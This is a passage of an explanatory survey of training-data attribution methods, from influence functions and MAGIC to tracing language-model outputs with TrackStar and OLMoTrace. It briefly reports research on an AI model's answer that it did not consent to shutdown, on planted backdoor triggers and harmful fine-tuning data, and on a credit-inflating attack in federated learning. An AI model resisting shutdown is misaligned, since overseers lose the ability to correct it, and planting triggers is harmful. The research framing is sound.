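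| Representer points | Final model with a retrained last layer | Retraining one layer, then one product per record | What share of the output comes from this record? |
| Nearest neighbours | Final model | One run of the model per record | Which records does the model treat as similar to this case? |
| Information loss | Final model | About one pass over the training data | How much less certain would the output be without these records? |
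| Training feature attribution | Final model | One gradient per record, then a map for each selected record | Which part of this record affects the model's learning about this case? |

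## How well training-data scores hold up under test

The methods described so far can give a lender different lists of past loans for the same applicant. Only retraining shows which loans would have changed her score, so researchers judge a method mainly by how well it predicts the results of retraining. But a neural network starts training from random parameters and processes the records in a random order, so two runs on the same loans can give her different scores. A test therefore has to separate the effect of the data from the effect of chance.

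### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of the records, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and note its output for the case.
3. Predict each of these outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the records in the subset.
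4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and take the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose the lender does this for the applicant with four subsets.

| Subset | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.74 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.83 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks and *n* is the number of subsets. The two ranks differ only for B and C, by one each, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ranking would give 1, and scores unrelated to the truth would give about 0. In practice, researchers use many more subsets and average the result over many cases.

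The test doesn't measure the size of the effects. The prediction for subset A is off by 0.06, and multiplying every attribution score by ten would leave the result at 0.8. As with datamodels, random subsets also show little about unusual groups of records, because a subset that leaves out 1% of the loans leaves out only about four of the 400 badly kept records.

Randomness in training also limits how high the test result can be. Suppose the choice of subset makes the applicant's risk vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and chance in training adds independent variation of the same size. Even a method that perfectly predicted the average risk for each subset would then have an ordinary correlation of only 0.71 with the risk from one run per subset. If the lender trained ten models on each subset and averaged their outputs, the limit would rise to 0.95, but this would take ten times as much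 training. A low result can therefore mean that the method is bad or that the tester trained too few models per subset.

### Easier tests

Many studies avoid retraining by checking whether a method finds mislabelled training records. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) calls this a proxy task. A lender could find many wrong labels by listing the loans that the model predicts worst, but that list would be the same for every applicant, so it would not explain any individual's score.

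Another common check uses a test case that is an exact copy of a training record. If the model classifies the case correctly, the method should rank that record as the most influential. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) gives a counterexample. Suppose an applicant has the same features as a past borrower who repaid, and many similar borrowers also repaid. Removing the matching borrower from the training data would barely change the applicant's score. But removing a single nearby borrower who defaulted could change it considerably, because his record may determine where the model divides good risks from bad. A method that correctly ranked him first would fail the check.

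K and Søgaard prefer to plant corrupted records in the training data and check whether a method finds them, as Tailor and colleagues later did with stamped images. The cause is then known, but it is also strong and unusual, and most loans in the training data affect an applicant's score far less.

### Scores that change with the random seed

Influence functions performed poorly in early tests on large networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested them on datasets ranging from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks such as LeNet, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also depended on the penalty on large weights, the approximation of the inverse Hessian, and the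 choice of test cases.

Depth and width can't fully explain the fragility of influence scores, because Bae and colleagues found that the scores also failed to predict the results of retraining the shallow LeNet from scratch. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for the fragility unclear. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), they re-examined the experiments, including the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate the scores.

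K and Søgaard showed that the true effects themselves are unstable. They trained small image networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s (1,000 training images) and the letter A from B (about 800). They changed only the random initial parameters, recomputed every score, and compared the two sets of scores. The table gives averages over six pairs of training runs and 200 test images. The top tenths of two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average.

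| Method | Rank correlation, digits | Rank correlation, letters | Overlap of top tenth, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.00 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 26% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.90 | 62% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.87 | 0.82 | 55% |

Changing the order of the data or the number of records per training step, instead of the initial parameters, gave a similar pattern. The leave-one-out row matters most because it contains no approximation. The images whose removal changed one model's loss were almost unrelated to the images that mattered for the same model trained from different initial parameters. The networks were 95% to 100% accurate on these very easy tasks, so removing one image probably had hardly any effect and most of the measured difference was due to chance. A lender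 would still face the same problem when measuring the effect of one loan among ten thousand.

The other methods are more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. Representer points and gradient similarity were among the least sensitive methods in these experiments but the worst at finding planted records. K and Søgaard recommend averaging any method's scores over several trained models, which made all of the methods more stable. Averaged TracIn scores were the best at finding planted records on both datasets.

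Deng and colleagues cite Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, for the broader point that randomness in training makes tests of attribution less reliable. This randomness can easily hide the effect of one record. Suppose that removing one loan lowers the applicant's risk by 0.001 on average, and her risk varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the averages of two groups of *m* runs has a standard error of 0.02 × √(2/*m*). To reduce this to 0.0005, half the effect, the lender needs 3,200 runs with the loan and 3,200 without it. At an hour per run, the 6,400 runs would take almost nine months. But removing the 400 badly kept loans lowers her risk by 0.25, which would be clear from one run with them and one without.

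### Predicting the spread of possible models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Training is random, so the same data could produce many different models, and no method should be expected to predict which one a particular run will produce. A method can predict how the whole distribution of models shifts when a record is missing, which they call distributional attribution.

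Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.75. It trains four models on all its loans and four more without one particular loan.

| Training data | Applicant's risk in four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All loans | 0.78, 0.79, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 |
| One loan removed | 0.68, 0.74, 0.86, 0.92 | 0.80 |

Her average risk is unchanged, so an ordinary influence score would be zero. But the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.095. All four models refuse her with the loan, and two accept her without it. The Wasserstein distance is one way to measure such a change. It pairs the two sorted lists, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Here the differences are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.079.

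Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a record of this kind in a small artificial regression task. Removing it barely changed the average prediction but made the models disagree sharply. On handwritten digits, they picked training images whose removal should make the networks agree more, and retraining confirmed this. The linear datamodeling score would miss such effects because it only measures how well a method ranks changes in the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose versions of the score that compare other features of the distribution.

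An analyst can avoid retraining without each record by training several models on all the data and using influence functions to estimate how removing a record would change each model's output. The adjusted outputs serve as a sample of what models trained without the record would have produced. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify this with a theorem about unrolled differentiation, a method that follows a small change in one record's weight through every training step. If training runs long enough and settles at a local minimum, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence formula, apart from movements in directions where the loss is flat. The theorem holds under several technical conditions, including step sizes that shrink in the right way, but does not require the single best fit assumed in the original derivation.

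On a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training. This shows that the methods agree with each other, but it doesn't test either one against retraining. In a separate check on the same data, the predicted distribution was closer to the distribution after real retraining than the original distribution was. The theory has good evidence on small networks, but a lender would have to train several models to use it.

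### When only the finished model is available

An auditor often receives a model and its training data but no record of how training went. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody can then work out what a past loan contributed to training. They propose instead measuring sensitivity, which is how the existing model would change if it were trained further without that loan.

If the model had not finished training, further training would change the applicant's score even with every loan included, so the auditor subtracts that change. Suppose her predicted risk falls from 0.80 to 0.77 when he continues training without one loan, and to 0.78 when he continues with all of them. The loan's sensitivity score is 0.77 − 0.78 = −0.01, not −0.03. He repeats the comparison with different random orders of the data and averages the results.

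Wei and colleagues used this procedure as the standard for judging faster methods. They tested four tabular datasets, including one from the FICO credit competition, as well as photographs and film reviews. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training records one at a time and repeated the further training with 100 random seeds, so a tabular dataset required about 10,000 short training runs.

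Multiplying the gradients of a record and a case, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint, matched the standard well after a little further training, but the match worsened as training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never matched the standard as well as the gradient product did at its best. Both methods did much worse on photographs and text than on tables, and TRAK restricted to one model did not approximate the standard well on any of the three. Influence functions usually beat plain gradient products. These results reverse that ranking, partly because the standard is different. The choice of method depends on how much further training is appropriate, which nobody has settled.

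Averaging over seeds brought the standard closer to what the fast methods estimate, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. This supports the view that random variation was obscuring part of the signal. But sensitivity is narrower than contribution. For example, a loan may have pushed the model towards a bad rule early in training, and the finished model may still follow that rule when the auditor removes the loan.

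### MAGIC and the effect on one fixed run

A lender who controls the training process can remove the randomness from it by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the records. The same loans then always produce the same model, so any change in the model after some loans are removed is due to their removal. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution and designed MAGIC for it.

MAGIC computes exactly how the final output responds to a tiny change in each record's weight. It works backwards from the output through the training steps, adding up each record's contribution at each step. Using the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the section on influence functions, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and each of two steps moves θ halfway to the mean of 4, first to 2 and then to 3. In the first step, the 10 adds 0.5 × (10 − 0)/4 = 1.25 to θ. The second step halves that contribution to 0.625,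 because it closes half of any remaining distance to the mean, and the 10 adds another 0.5 × (10 − 2)/4 = 1. In total, θ responds to the weight of the 10 at a rate of 1.625.

MAGIC would therefore predict that the run ends at 3 − 1.625 = 1.375 if the weight of the 10 falls from one to zero. Rerunning the two steps gives about 1.22. The results differ because the rate, though exact, applies only to tiny changes, and this change removes a quarter of the data.

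When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and a large-scale version of influence functions did no better than guessing. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes caused by removing data, which the other methods did not. Its predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data rose to 20%.

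The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because they estimate how models behave on average over training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom scored them on one particular run, including behaviour that depends on its random seed. Even so, a score of 0.96 is close to the maximum.

Explaining each case this way takes three to five times as long as training the model. If training takes an hour, the lender would need three to five hours for one applicant and four to seven months for a thousand. TRAK takes longer for a single case, but its total time hardly grows with the number of cases.

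MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a slightly larger change in a record's weight leads to a slightly larger change in the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then leaves out the effects of the data used in those steps. A lender that wants to use MAGIC has to plan for it before training. If it trained its model in the ordinary way and didn't save the seed, it cannot apply MAGIC afterwards to the model that scored the applicant.

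### Inflating one's own score

People have a reason to manipulate attribution scores once money depends on them. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends out the current model, each participant trains it further on its own records, and the server averages the changes they send back. The server may also compute each participant's Shapley value, for instance to divide the revenue.

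Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that one participant can raise its own value without stealing data or interfering with the server. The attacker uses an image generator to invent training examples, mainly from classes missing from its own data. It adjusts them until they push the model in roughly the direction the shared model has been moving, and about as strongly, then trains on a mixture of real and invented examples and reports the result as usual.

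In the main experiment, ten participants trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker rose from last place to second as its share of the credit grew from 0.055 to 0.168. Across nine combinations of datasets and networks, the attacker always started last and ended between second and seventh. A standard defence that removes unusual updates detected the attacker less often than picking a participant at random would have.

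Gao and colleagues say that the attack preserves accuracy, but this is only roughly true, since accuracy fell by more than four percentage points in one combination and rose by seven in another. Examples from missing classes may have improved the model where accuracy rose. If so, the Shapley value correctly credited a useful update, and the mistake was to treat it as a measure of the participant's real data. The disguised lending model that misled LIME and SHAP relied on a similar gap between what a score measures and what people think it means.

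### Checking scores that somebody else computed

The lender that computes the scores can cheat too. Suppose several companies supply it with loan records, and it pays each in proportion to its records' scores. A supplier without the computing power for thousands of training runs can't check those scores and has to trust the lender.

The supplier might train a few models on random subsets and check how well the lender's scores predict those models' outputs. The number of runs needed depends on the precision wanted, not on the number of loans. But Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, show why this check is not enough. If the supplier measures an average squared error of 0.22, it can't tell whether the task is inherently hard or honest scores would have had an error of 0.022. A lender could halve every score, which would also halve every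 payment, and blame the larger error on the difficulty of the task.

The supplier therefore needs to know how far the lender's scores are from the best possible ones. Karchmer and colleagues use an earlier algorithm that estimates the error of the best scores without computing them. On its own, the algorithm requires training runs in proportion to 1/ε³, where ε is the largest gap in error that the supplier will accept. Their protocol has the lender do some of this work and lets the supplier spot-check it, which reduces the supplier's runs to the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, these terms are 1,000 and 100, before constant factors. If the lender cheats in any way, the supplier either detects it or still gets nearly optimal scores, except with a small probability chosen in advance.

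The guarantee covers the scores as a group and is weaker for any single loan. If the subsets are random halves of the data, the gap in error equals the sum of the squared mistakes in the scores, so one score could be wrong by as much as √ε. To guarantee that every score is within 0.01, the supplier would need ε = 0.0001, which makes 1/ε² a hundred million. The protocol is more practical for payments to large suppliers than for an applicant who asks about one loan. It also assumes a fixed random seed, and an honest lender who used a rough approximation might fail the check.

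### What it can mean that a record was behind a decision

Suppose MAGIC or a rerun with the same seed shows that the applicant's risk would have been 0.74 without one past loan in the training data. The lender's limit is 0.75, so it would have accepted her, which means the loan changed the decision of the model that scored her. But across a hundred other seeds, removing the loan might change her risk by only 0.001 on average, and in some of those runs the loan might have lowered her risk.

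If the applicant wants to know why this model refused her, the fixed run is the relevant comparison, because the lender used only one model. But when training isn't smooth, removing almost any loan can disturb the run enough to move her score by 0.06. Removing any one of hundreds of unrelated borrowers might then have got her the loan, so naming one of them would be accurate but would tell her very little.

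The average over many training runs suits a lender deciding which data to keep, since its next model will come from a new run. For an applicant close to the limit, the chance of refusal is more informative than the average risk. The lender can test a claim such as "Without these records, half of the models we might have trained would have accepted you", and the claim doesn't depend on an arbitrary random seed. An auditor who has only the finished model can say how removing a record now would change it, but not whether the record caused the refusal.

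For most single loans, these answers will differ, so anyone explaining the assessment honestly has to specify which one they are giving. For the 400 badly kept loans, the answers should largely agree, because removing all 400 loans has an effect more than ten times as large as the variation between runs assumed above. The applicant would therefore fall below the limit with almost any seed.

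## Tracing a language model's output to its training documents

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a large language model that reads each applicant's file and writes a short assessment. For this applicant, it writes, "Two missed payments within two years are a strong sign of default," and recommends refusal. She wants to know where that sentence came from.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and analysts usually explain the logarithm of that product instead of a risk score. A passage may also contain several statements, each with different sources.

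Language models train on far more data than ten thousand loans. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, according to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). Developers used nearly all of this text for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents, and then fine-tuned the model on a much smaller set of examples. Nobody can afford to pretrain such a model thousands of times, which rules out datamodels and Data Shapley. Many companies also keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot apply most of the methods below to those models. A lender that bought such a model would know no more about its training documents than the applicant does.

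### Three claims about a source

When a program displays documents beside an answer, it could mean any of three things.

| Claim | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The document influenced the output | Retrain without it, or estimate the effect | Whether the document states what the output states |
| The document contains the same words | Search the training data | Whether the model would have written the same thing without it |
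| The system retrieved the document while answering | Read the log of the model's input | Whether the document changed the answer |

The third claim concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. Each retrieved document is part of the input, like the applicant's income, so an analyst can delete it and run the model again to see whether the output changes.

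A bank's manual might contain the exact sentence about missed payments, although the model would have written it anyway after training on thousands of similar ones. A newspaper article about defaults might have made the sentence more likely without sharing a phrase with it. Some links support none of the three claims. Google's Gemini app, for example, can search the web after the answer is finished and show pages that resemble it. (A later section covers how readers respond to cited sources.)

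### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier attempt had used 300 million. They kept the damped Gauss-Newton formula described earlier and found a cheaper way to invert the Hessian, called EK-FAC:

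1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring the Hessian entries that link different layers.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the value coming in multiplied by the slope of the loss at the weight's output. Assume that these two quantities vary independently. The layer's part of the Hessian then splits into two small tables, one for the inputs and one for the output slopes. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each table has a million entries, while the full one would have a trillion.
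3. Use the small tables only to choose a set of directions in which to measure curvature. Then measure the curvature along each direction from actual gradients, which corrects some of the error from step 2.
4. Add the damping to each measured curvature and divide by the result.

Even if computing the inverse takes little time, ranking the whole training set for one output would require a gradient for every document, which takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. First, they considered only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the output, but this misses passages related only in meaning. Second, they compressed the gradients of many outputs to fit in memory together, so that they could compute each training gradient once and use it for every output. This let them scan at least 10 million passages, still only a fraction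 of the training data.

The most influential passages depended on the model's size. In one test, an AI assistant had answered that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

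No single passage had much influence. In another test, a top passage for the largest model had an influence of 0.126, which means that one more copy in the training data would multiply the probability of the answer by e^0.126, or about 1.13. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight outputs, and no passage had an influence above 1. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence. A list of ten documents would therefore leave out most of what shaped the applicant's assessment. A passage also had almost no influence if phrases related to the answer came before phrases related to the prompt.

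The evidence for these scores is indirect. Grosse and colleagues checked them against the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining, and only on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. They left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and did not cover fine-tuning. The assistant that gave the answers was larger than any model whose influences they computed. They usually set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether such scores were errors. Setting them aside probably makes the published examples look more sensible than the raw rankings.

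### Stating a fact and helping a model recall it

Factual questions allow a more systematic test because researchers can check whether a document contains the answer. *TRAK* describes fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. Early tests were easy because each fact had only about 300 wrong candidates. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, instead searched all 365 million web passages (160 billion tokens) that their 8-billion-parameter model had trained on.

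The TrackStar method computes a gradient for each passage, corrects it for curvature and compresses it to a vector of 65,536 numbers. It then scales every vector to the same length, much as RelatIF does, so that passages with large gradients do not dominate. The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes, but the analyst can reuse them for every later question.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, and with Gecko, which compares texts by meaning. Neither BM25 nor Gecko uses the language model. The test covered 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. For each fact, the reciprocal rank is 1 if the first passage listed contains the fact, 1/2 if the fact first appears in the second passage, and so on. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step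 on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Word search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar found.

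Many influential passages seem to support a guess. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. That passage presumably strengthened the link between the name and Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

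The size of the gap depends partly on the test. Measuring influence by taking one more training step favors methods that rank passages by their gradients, because the step itself follows the gradient. It also measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during training if the model learned the fact early. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's passages stated the facts more often as models grew and trained for longer. If this trend continues, the two kinds of source may overlap more in today's models, but a correct answer could still come from passages that don't contain it.

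### Where influence estimates missed the cause

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on examples they had planted in the training data. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others fixed. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90.48%. With harmless examples alone, the rate was 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the increase.

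For each harmful answer, Li and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20 harmful ones. For Llama 2, three influence estimates succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, less often than the 8% expected from a random choice. Ranking examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time. When the model explained how to commit insider trading, the influence estimates put examples about recycling paper or linear regression first, while the similarity method put first an example about identity theft. The similarity method was less accurate below the top rank. Its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral.

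Similarity also performed better when the task was to find training examples of the same class as the output, such as the same emotion or type of grammar exercise. That test assumes that influential examples resemble the output, which is what similarity measures. The harmful examples are better evidence because their effect was visible in the model's behaviour. But removing any one of them may have changed little, as with the 400 badly kept loans, so a low influence score for each could be correct but not help to find the group.

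Li and colleagues blamed errors in the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They also blamed the definition itself, because a change in parameters need not change the model's behaviour. Results from TrackStar suggest that scaling the gradients to equal length could partly help. In the Wikipedia test, this scaling raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064, for plain products of gradients, to 0.266. Li and colleagues' formula does not include this scaling.

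More recent results, however, support their main finding. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) planted hidden triggers and wrong labels in training data. Representation similarity was again better at finding the triggers, and the size of an example's gradient was at least as good as influence scores at finding the wrong labels. When he fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter model to classify film reviews, the best linear datamodeling score was only about 0.07. He suggests that a pretrained model barely depends on any single fine-tuning example, which would leave little for any method to detect.

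### Finding the same words in 4.6 trillion tokens

Searching for exact matches avoids gradients and Hessians altogether. OLMoTrace does this for the Allen Institute's open models in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
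3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the answer as the query.

The first step is fast because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Suppose the program looks up "missed payments raise the risk" and the phrase does not occur. The search ends between two neighbouring entries, such as "missed payments lead to fees" and "missed payments reduce your score". The longest match, here "missed payments", must be with one of these neighbours, so the program needs only one lookup for each position in the answer.

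On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, OLMoTrace's main search took 4.46 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors. Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace to check facts. If a model says Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a matching page and judge whether that source is reliable.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer, or as evidence or citations for it. A matching page may be wrong, or may quote the sentence to reject it. But they also say the method relies on a rule of thumb that matching documents are likely to be influential. The results from Chang and colleagues support this only loosely, since passages found by shared words affected the model less than half as much as those found by TrackStar.

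For assessments, the matches may also be mostly outside the decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably short, so a small share is expected. Even so, the lender might find where the wording about missed payments came from and learn nothing about why the model recommended refusal.

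The absence of a match doesn't show that the model produced something new. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each changed name breaks a match into shorter pieces, which many files share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method's, although it did better on passages of 7 tokens. A paraphrased sentence about credit risk would probably cause the same problem.

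### Doing the expensive work at a different time

Most influence methods recompute every training gradient after training has finished, even though the gradients were already computed and discarded during training. Traceprop compresses them with small random matrices and saves them as they are computed, together with the statistics for an EK-FAC-style correction. During LoRA fine-tuning, Nautiyal measured the extra time as 2.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for an existing tool, LogIX.

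He could test the quality of the attribution scores only on a small model trained from scratch, because the measure he used, the linear datamodeling score, requires hundreds of training runs. Traceprop scored 0.641 on that model and LogIX scored 0.639, so Traceprop saves time but doesn't improve the quality of the attributions. It can't be used on a model whose developer kept no gradients, and nobody has shown that it works for pretraining on trillions of tokens.

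Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate a training passage's influence on an output by training on the output and measuring how the loss on the passage changes. They can do this because the influence formula multiplies the gradient of the passage, the inverse curvature and the gradient of the output, and swapping the two gradients doesn't change the result. Their method, DABGO, trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. Passages whose loss differs most between the copies rank highest. The score uses only the size of the difference, so a high rank doesn't show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

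Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-type models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of old books. They trained each model for one more step on the passages each method ranked highest. With the top ten Wikipedia passages, the probability of the output changed by 77.7% for DABGO, 57.0% for BM25 and 8.9% for TrackStar, which was no better than random passages (8.8%). TrackStar had beaten BM25 on the same kind of test in the 8-billion-parameter model, so how the methods rank depends heavily on the model and the task.

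Unlike most work on language models, this study also included retraining. Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four outputs of the book model and retrained it from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by DABGO increased the loss on the outputs more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. Four outputs is a small sample, but retraining directly measures the effect of leaving passages out. The main obstacle to using DABGO is that it needs two full passes over the training data, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for industrial models.

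*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) describes a method that does most of its computation before there is a new case to explain. For each training record, the method continues training from the finished model twice, once with the record's weight slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered, and saves the resulting parameter changes. For a new case, it runs the model once with each set of shifted parameters and divides the difference in output by the difference in weight. With enough steps of continued training, the result approaches the value given by the damped influence formula, and the method never has to compute a gradient for the new case.

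Ma and Nyarko stopped seeing much improvement after about 200 steps per record. For ten thousand loans, that means two million steps, even with a variant that saves computation by simulating only the raised weight, followed by 20,000 runs of the model for each applicant. The shift saved for each record also has as many numbers as the model has parameters, unless it is compressed. This much computation and storage might be acceptable for a few large sources, such as publishers who want payment when a model uses their articles, which is one of the uses Ma and Nyarko have in mind. Their only experiments used a 110,000-parameter classifier of handwritten digits. The method had a linear datamodeling score of 0.49 but a correlation of only 0.02 with true leave-one-out effects. These results were comparable to those of the best existing methods, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work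 on language models.

### Judging attribution by its use in pretraining

Since full retraining is impractical for large models, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, propose judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose better training data. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run that produced it, but if developers can use it to learn why certain documents help, they can look for the same property in new text. They should then compare this selection rule with methods that need less compute, giving each approach the same total computing budget and counting the compute used to discover the rule.

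Matlin and colleagues stress that a document's past influence on a model doesn't establish its future value. Documents that taught a model a skill may add nothing once the model has learned it, and others become useful only later. They list five questions about training data: which data contributed, what might explain the contribution, whether that explanation predicts new outcomes, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shaped the model's internal computation. Answering one question well doesn't settle the others. For instance, a change to the data may work even if the reason for making it was wrong.

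Their main example is an earlier study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing the top half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When they corrected for this and penalised only about 2% of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, in models of up to a billion parameters. This is stronger evidence against the doubts about influence functions than any ranking test, because acting on the scores changed the model as intended. It does not show that influence functions were worth the computation, since a classifier of toxic words that needs little compute might have done as well.

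Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and say that their position fails if rules derived from attribution cannot outperform selection methods that need less compute on new data. This standard suits developers, who can change the next model, better than it suits the applicant. A method could correctly identify the documents behind her assessment and still be worse at choosing training data than a filter that takes little compute.

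## Whether seeing the training data changes trust

Suppose a loan officer sees ten past loans listed beside an applicant's score of 0.80. She might trust the score more because she can see some of the evidence behind it, or less because the loans look irrelevant. We can't predict her reaction from the accuracy of the attribution method. Researchers have to test this with people, but they have proposed new methods much more often than they have run such tests.

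A convincing experiment would need at least three groups. One would see only the score, one would also see the most influential loans, and one would instead see the score with loans chosen in some other way, such as at random. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether a rise in trust came from seeing influential loans or from having more to look at. The experiment should also record what people decide, so that it measures reliance as well as trust. None of the experiments below does all of this. Most measure trust by questionnaire, which *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes as the usual practice in user studies.

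### Influential records for a water pipe

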